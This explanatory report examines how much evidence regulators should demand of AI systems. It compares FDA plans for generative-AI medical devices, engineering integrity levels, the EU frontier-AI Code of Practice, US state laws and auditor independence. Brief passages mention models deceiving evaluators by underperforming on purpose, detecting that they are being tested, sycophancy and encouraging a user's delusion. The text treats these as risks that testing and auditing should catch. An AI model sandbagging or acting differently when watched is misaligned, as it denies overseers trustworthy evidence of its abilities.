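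The staging makes sense, but 2,000 patients won't be enough for many outcomes. If 10% of patients die without the device, a trial with 1,000 in each group has an 80% chance of detecting a fall to about 6.5%, and few devices could save that many. Regulators would do better to base the trial's size on the smallest benefit or harm that matters, as MASAI's researchers did.

### The FDA's questions about generative AI

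Generative AI is harder to fit into these rules because a user can ask it anything. In August 2026 the FDA asked for advice in *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper that changes no policy. It would rate each function on two scales, one for how independently the software acts (from offering information to treating a patient by itself) and one for how much harm follows if someone relies on a wrong answer.

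Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) repeats some of the FDA's examples. Recommending hydrocortisone for poison ivy ranks low. Advising someone with chest pain whether to go to the emergency department ranks high, even though the software only provides information, and adding "talk to your doctor" wouldn't lower the ranking.

According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), manufacturers would first run benchmarks of clinical knowledge, communication and safety behavior, then confirm the results in conditions closer to real care. The options for confirming them range from replaying past cases, through "shadow deployment", in which the device runs on live cases without affecting treatment, to a prospective study. The FDA would test the finished product instead of the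 underlying model, and it would count sending too many people to the emergency department as an error, as well as sending too few. Both practices would have improved the chatbot studies described earlier.

The FDA also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before release in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get devices cleared, strongly favors this because a pre-launch study measures only one version of a product. Monitoring would catch a model that gets worse after an update. But if a chatbot tells someone with chest pain to stay at home, the manufacturer may never learn what happened to them. The trade is reasonable only where the company can observe the harm. Lenz (2026) points out in *Regulating a Moving Target* that the FDA has offered a similar trade for other devices but has been reluctant to make it.

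Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA's paper doesn't specify what testing each level of risk would need, or which health chatbots count as medical devices. Formal policy could be years away. The agency has received more than 500 comments with competing advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*.

### Integrity levels

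Engineers have been attaching numbers to risk levels for decades. IEC 61508 is an international standard for electronic safety systems, such as the one that shuts down a chemical reactor when the pressure gets too high. It defines four safety integrity levels (SILs). For systems in continuous use, they look like this:

| Level | Dangerous failures per hour must be below | Who assesses the system |
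|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100,000 | An independent person |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1 million | An independent person or department |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10 million | An independent department or organization |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100 million | An independent organization |

Engineers choose the level by analyzing what would happen if the system failed, how often people are exposed to the danger, and whether they could escape it. Greater potential harm requires a lower failure rate and a more independent assessor.

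Under ISO 26262, the standard for cars, engineers score each hazard for severity (1 to 3), how often the car is in a situation where the hazard matters (1 to 4) and how hard it would be for the driver to control (1 to 3). The standard uses a table to convert these scores into levels, which is equivalent to adding them up. A total of 10 gives level D, the strictest; 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. Anything lower needs only ordinary quality control.

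Steering that locks at high speed scores 3 + 4 + 3 = 10, so it gets level D. If the same fault could occur only in a rare situation that scored 2 for exposure instead of 4, the total would be 8, which is level B. A robotaxi has no driver to take over, so its control score will usually be the worst possible.

Commercial aviation has the best-known target. A failure that would probably destroy the aircraft must be "extremely improbable", which regulators interpret as no more than one per billion flight hours. The number came from a rough calculation. Serious accidents used to happen about once per million flight hours, and about a tenth of them came from faults in the aircraft's systems. Regulators assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided the risk among them:

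$$\frac{10^{-6} \times 0.1}{100} = 10^{-9}$$

The target therefore applies to each type of failure separately. An aircraft with 100 such types, each exactly at the limit, would average one catastrophic failure per 10 million hours.

### What testing can't show, and what engineers do instead

No test program could demonstrate a failure rate as low as one per billion hours. By the rule of three, showing this with 95% confidence would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 342 years for a thousand aircraft flying day and night. The NASA researchers Ricky Butler and George Finelli made this point about life-critical software in 1993. Faster computers haven't solved the problem, because simulated hours count only if the simulation includes whatever would cause the failure.

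Engineers get around the problem partly through design. Suppose two channels can each control an aircraft's rudder, and each fails once in 100,000 hours. If the failures are independent, the chance that both fail in the same hour is

$$10^{-5} \times 10^{-5} = 10^{-10}$$

which is ten times better than the target. Showing that a single channel meets its own limit takes about 300,000 hours, which is feasible with many units on test. Aviation rules also forbid designs in which any single failure is catastrophic, however unlikely that failure is.

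The multiplication assumes that errors are independent, which is its weak point. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programs written separately to the same specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their errors were independent. Two AI models trained on similar data would probably share even more of their errors, so using one to check the other may provide much less protection than the multiplication implies.

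Aviation regulators don't ask for a failure rate for software. Their standard, DO-178C, sets 71 objectives for software whose failure could be catastrophic and 26 for software whose failure would be minor. At the strictest level, someone other than the developer must check 30 of the objectives. Engineers have to trace each piece of code to a written requirement and test every condition in it. This process doesn't prove a failure rate of one in a billion, but regulators accept it because software developed this way has a good record in service, and because safety cases and similar documents let others challenge the reasoning.

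A large language model doesn't fit this method. Nobody wrote its billions of parameters to meet requirements, so they can't be traced back to any. Developers can still borrow the design principle and put simpler components around the model, such as a limit on what it can spend or a shutdown control that it can't reach. They could then test those components to a much higher standard than the model itself.

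Basing the required evidence on the potential harm also fails if someone misjudges that harm. Boeing's 737 MAX had software that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the aircraft was close to stalling. Boeing rated an unwanted activation in normal flight as "major", two steps below catastrophic, because it assumed that pilots would respond within seconds. The evidence may have been adequate for that rating, but the rating was wrong, and it allowed the software to rely on one sensor at a time. Bad sensor data activated the software on two flights, one in 2018 and one in 2019, and 346 people died.

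### What frontier AI developers must show

The European Union has the closest thing to an integrity standard for frontier AI. Its AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce "systemic" risks, such as help with weapons or loss of human control. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) explains how to comply, but it is voluntary, and developers can demonstrate compliance by other means, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

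Developers who sign the Code commit to evaluations of "high scientific and technical rigour". This includes the external validity and reproducibility described earlier, as well as internal validity, which means that the result is accurate in the test setting. Developers can show internal validity with large enough samples, repeated runs and checks that the model didn't train on the test questions. They can show external validity by documenting how the test differs from the real world.

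The Code is unusually specific about several problems that came up in earlier cases. Testers must try as hard to draw out dangerous abilities as the attackers they are worried about would. They must minimize the risk that the model deceives them, including by underperforming. They should have access to the version with the fewest safeguards and enough time to test it, such as at least 20 business days, the Code's example. The signs that GPT-5.5 may have detected it was being tested would be relevant under these rules, as would a score that was still rising when the testing budget ran out.

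But the Code sets standards for the evidence without setting a limit on acceptable risk. Each developer writes its own criteria and decides whether its model meets them. IEC 61508, by contrast, sets the failure rate and leaves engineers to find the evidence. Under the Code, a developer could run an excellent test and still release a model that most people would consider too dangerous.

The Code also requires independent external evaluation, with two exceptions. The first is for a developer that searches early and finds no qualified evaluator, though it must then account for the extra uncertainty. The second is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model. To qualify, the model must score no higher than the reference on lightweight benchmarks of relevant abilities, and the developer must know of no other reason to think it is riskier.

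This second exception resembles 510(k) clearance. The reference can be a model that was on the market before the Code existed, so it may never have gone through the Code's full assessment. The Code is stricter than 510(k) in some ways, because the developer needs detailed knowledge of the reference model and any newer reference must have completed the full process. Frontier models usually outscore their predecessors, so the exception will probably matter more for smaller releases. Still, whether a developer has to do the rigorous test depends on the result of a light one, which is less likely to detect a model that underperforms on purpose.

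### Enforcement in Europe

The EU's AI Office gained the power to enforce these duties on August 2, 2026. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that the European Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to the market and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. The rules for high-risk AI systems, which cover specific uses instead of general models, won't apply until December 2027, or August 2028 for systems built into regulated products such as medical devices (Xinhua, *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2*, 2026).

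Regulators can use their power to inspect models only if they have staff with the skills to do so. The unit responsible for evaluation had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter had called for 100, in a statement published with Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. They expected the rules to cover between 5 and 15 companies, so 36 staff would mean about two to seven per company. That may be enough to check a developer's reports, but not to repeat much of its testing.

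### Duties to publish, to test and to be audited

In the US, an AI developer may have to publish its safety plans, carry out tests, or let an outsider check what it has done. Politicians and companies often conflate these three duties, but separating them makes the requirements easier to compare.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, mainly requires publication. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that build large frontier models will have to publish a safety framework and report critical incidents within 72 hours. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation. A similar Illinois law takes effect the same day and will also require annual independent audits from 2028. In July 2026, the law firm Morrison Foerster described it as the first state law to require such audits.

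Under their voluntary agreement with the White House, six leading companies have promised to hire outside auditors and form internal safety teams by December 31, 2026. Reuters reported that the minimum standards for internal controls aren't due until January 31, 2027, so the companies will choose their auditors before those standards are settled.

| Rules | Duty to publish | Duty to test | Duty to be audited |
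|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Summaries, where needed to assess or reduce systemic risk | Yes, to a stated standard of rigor | Outside evaluation of models, with exceptions |
| New York, from 2027 | Safety framework | No standard for the quality of tests | No |
| Illinois, from 2027 | Safety framework | No standard for the quality of tests | Every year from 2028 |
| White House accord | Not its main purpose | Standards for internal controls due in January 2027 | Auditor hired by December 31, 2026, voluntarily |

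None of these duties can replace the others. If OpenAI had published an accurate description of its release process in April 2025, readers might have noticed that it had no sycophancy test, but publication alone would not have added one. An auditor checking only whether OpenAI followed its own framework would have passed the release if the framework didn't mention sycophancy.

Buyers can impose duties of their own. *The Law of Evaluation* (Ho, Martin and Tagal, 2026) describes US rules that require federal agencies to test "high-impact" AI under realistic conditions before using it, and to have an independent reviewer within the agency check the risk assessment. Private buyers have no such protection. A law school with experts in AI governance nearly signed a contract that barred it from any "test or review" of the AI system. The vendor dropped the clause after last-minute negotiations, which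 suggests that other buyers who notice such a clause could get it removed.

### Levels of assurance for AI companies

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to rate how much confidence an audit of a frontier developer deserves. AAL-1 reflects the best current practice, in which the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and mostly examines particular systems. At AAL-2, the auditor sees more confidential information, takes less on trust and examines the whole company, including models it uses only internally. At AAL-4, the auditor could rule out any significant deception by the company.

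The paper recommends AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 soon for the leading companies. It considers AAL-3 and AAL-4 not yet feasible. On this scale, METR's review of the Opus 4.6 risk report probably exceeded AAL-1 in its access to confidential text, but it falls short of AAL-2 because it covered only one report on one model, not the whole company.

The levels would help readers tell how thorough an audit was. At present, "independently audited" could mean a week with the public version of a chatbot or months inside the company. An audit's conclusions would also expire when its assumptions no longer hold, which would have dealt with one of the objections to DeepMind's safety case.

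However, an assurance level describes how thoroughly someone checked a system, while an integrity level describes how safe the system has to be. For example, an AAL-2 audit could establish with fair confidence that a model is dangerous. The recommendations also depend on how advanced the developer is, not on what people will do with the model. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that choosing the right level for each purpose is complex.

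The 2024 survey *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* listed a version of this problem, which is still open: how much rigor an evaluation needs for a given use. Two of the survey's authors, Anka Reuel and Ben Bucknall, are also among the auditing paper's many co-authors. A car engineer can score severity, exposure and control because a brake has one function. A language model may write a poem for one user and advise another on chest pain, and the developer often doesn't know which uses will matter until after release.

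The FDA assesses a finished product according to its medical use, while the EU Code focuses on a few severe risks from the underlying model. Neither approach covers dangerous uses that fall outside medical devices and systemic risks, such as a general chatbot encouraging a user's delusion.

Another option is to use a cheap test to decide which models need more rigorous evaluation. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house research center, recommends a tiered strategy that reserves the most rigorous and costly evaluations for some models. This could save a lot of money, but dangerous models that pass the cheap test would never reach the second one. If the cheap test misses a fifth of the dangerous models, the system can catch at most 80% of them, even if the second test is perfect. A regulator should therefore make the first test sensitive enough to miss few dangerous models,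 even if it raises many false alarms, and check a random sample of the models that pass.

### Whether the cost is justified

Companies mainly object that stricter rules delay useful products. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) warns that a badly calibrated framework could keep helpful tools from patients and discourage investment. That harm is real, as the argument over driverless cars showed. Stricter rules also burden some companies more than others. A startup that has yet to sell anything could be unable to afford a trial with thousands of patients, and investors reward clearance much more than proof of benefit.

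The argument is far weaker for frontier developers. The laboratory trial with 153 novices cost $1.9 million, less than 0.4% of a year's revenue for the smallest company that New York's law covers. Time matters more than money to these companies, and 20 business days is a noticeable delay when competitors release models every few months. Unlike a voluntary promise, a rule that applies to all of them reduces the disadvantage of waiting.

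Sharing the cost of trials would be a better way to help small medical companies than lowering the standard of evidence, which would save them money but leave patients to bear the risk. Hospitals could run trials as part of their normal care, as Sweden did, and until the results are in, insurers could pay for a new device only for patients in a trial. Abulibdeh and colleagues similarly suggest that insurers tie payment to proven benefit.

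### Box-ticking

Detailed rules can also produce worse evidence if developers focus on meeting the requirements instead of assessing the danger. A developer could satisfy most of the Code's examples of internal validity by using a large sample, repeated runs and significance tests on questions that don't measure the risk. Lists of good practice, such as RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025), help testers who want to do well, but they can't ensure that reluctant testers choose relevant questions.

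Brundage and colleagues worry that audits could become a "checkbox exercise". They want auditors to choose their own measures and change the scope when something unexpected turns up, instead of confirming tests the company has selected. This makes audits harder to compare and more dependent on the auditor's judgment. It is probably still the right choice while the science is young, because a fixed list of tests would have left out sycophancy in 2024 and may leave out the next fault. Known dangers can have fixed tests, as long as auditors also spend part of their time looking for other dangers.

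### Who pays the auditor

An auditor with that much discretion has to be independent. The EU Code requires outside evaluators to have no "financial, operational, or management dependence" on the developer. A firm that earns most of its income from three AI companies might meet that definition and still be reluctant to fail one of them. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI are expanding their work with outside evaluators while doubts persist about the field's independence.

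Financial auditors have also long depended on the companies they audit for income. Arthur Andersen earned more from Enron in 2000 for consulting than for auditing, and it approved accounts that hid the company's debts. After Enron collapsed, Congress created a board to inspect auditors. Brundage and colleagues want a similar body for AI, with the power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation. They also recommend that auditors disclose their financial ties and wait before moving to or from a company they audit, and they recommend looking for ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on these companies.

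A two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat provides evidence that payment affects what auditors report. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Each plant normally chose and paid its own auditor, and the auditors tended to report pollution just below the legal limit when it was really higher. Esther Duflo and colleagues studied 473 plants. For a random half of them, they assigned the auditor at random, paid a fixed fee from a central fund and had other technicians repeat some of the measurements. Those auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the limit, and the plants then reduced their pollution.

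AI developers could pay into a similar fund, and a public body could choose the auditor and have a second team repeat some of the tests. Assigning auditors at random would achieve little at first, because only a handful of organizations can evaluate a frontier model and most of them already work with the developers. Repeating tests doesn't require many auditors, so a regulator could start with that.
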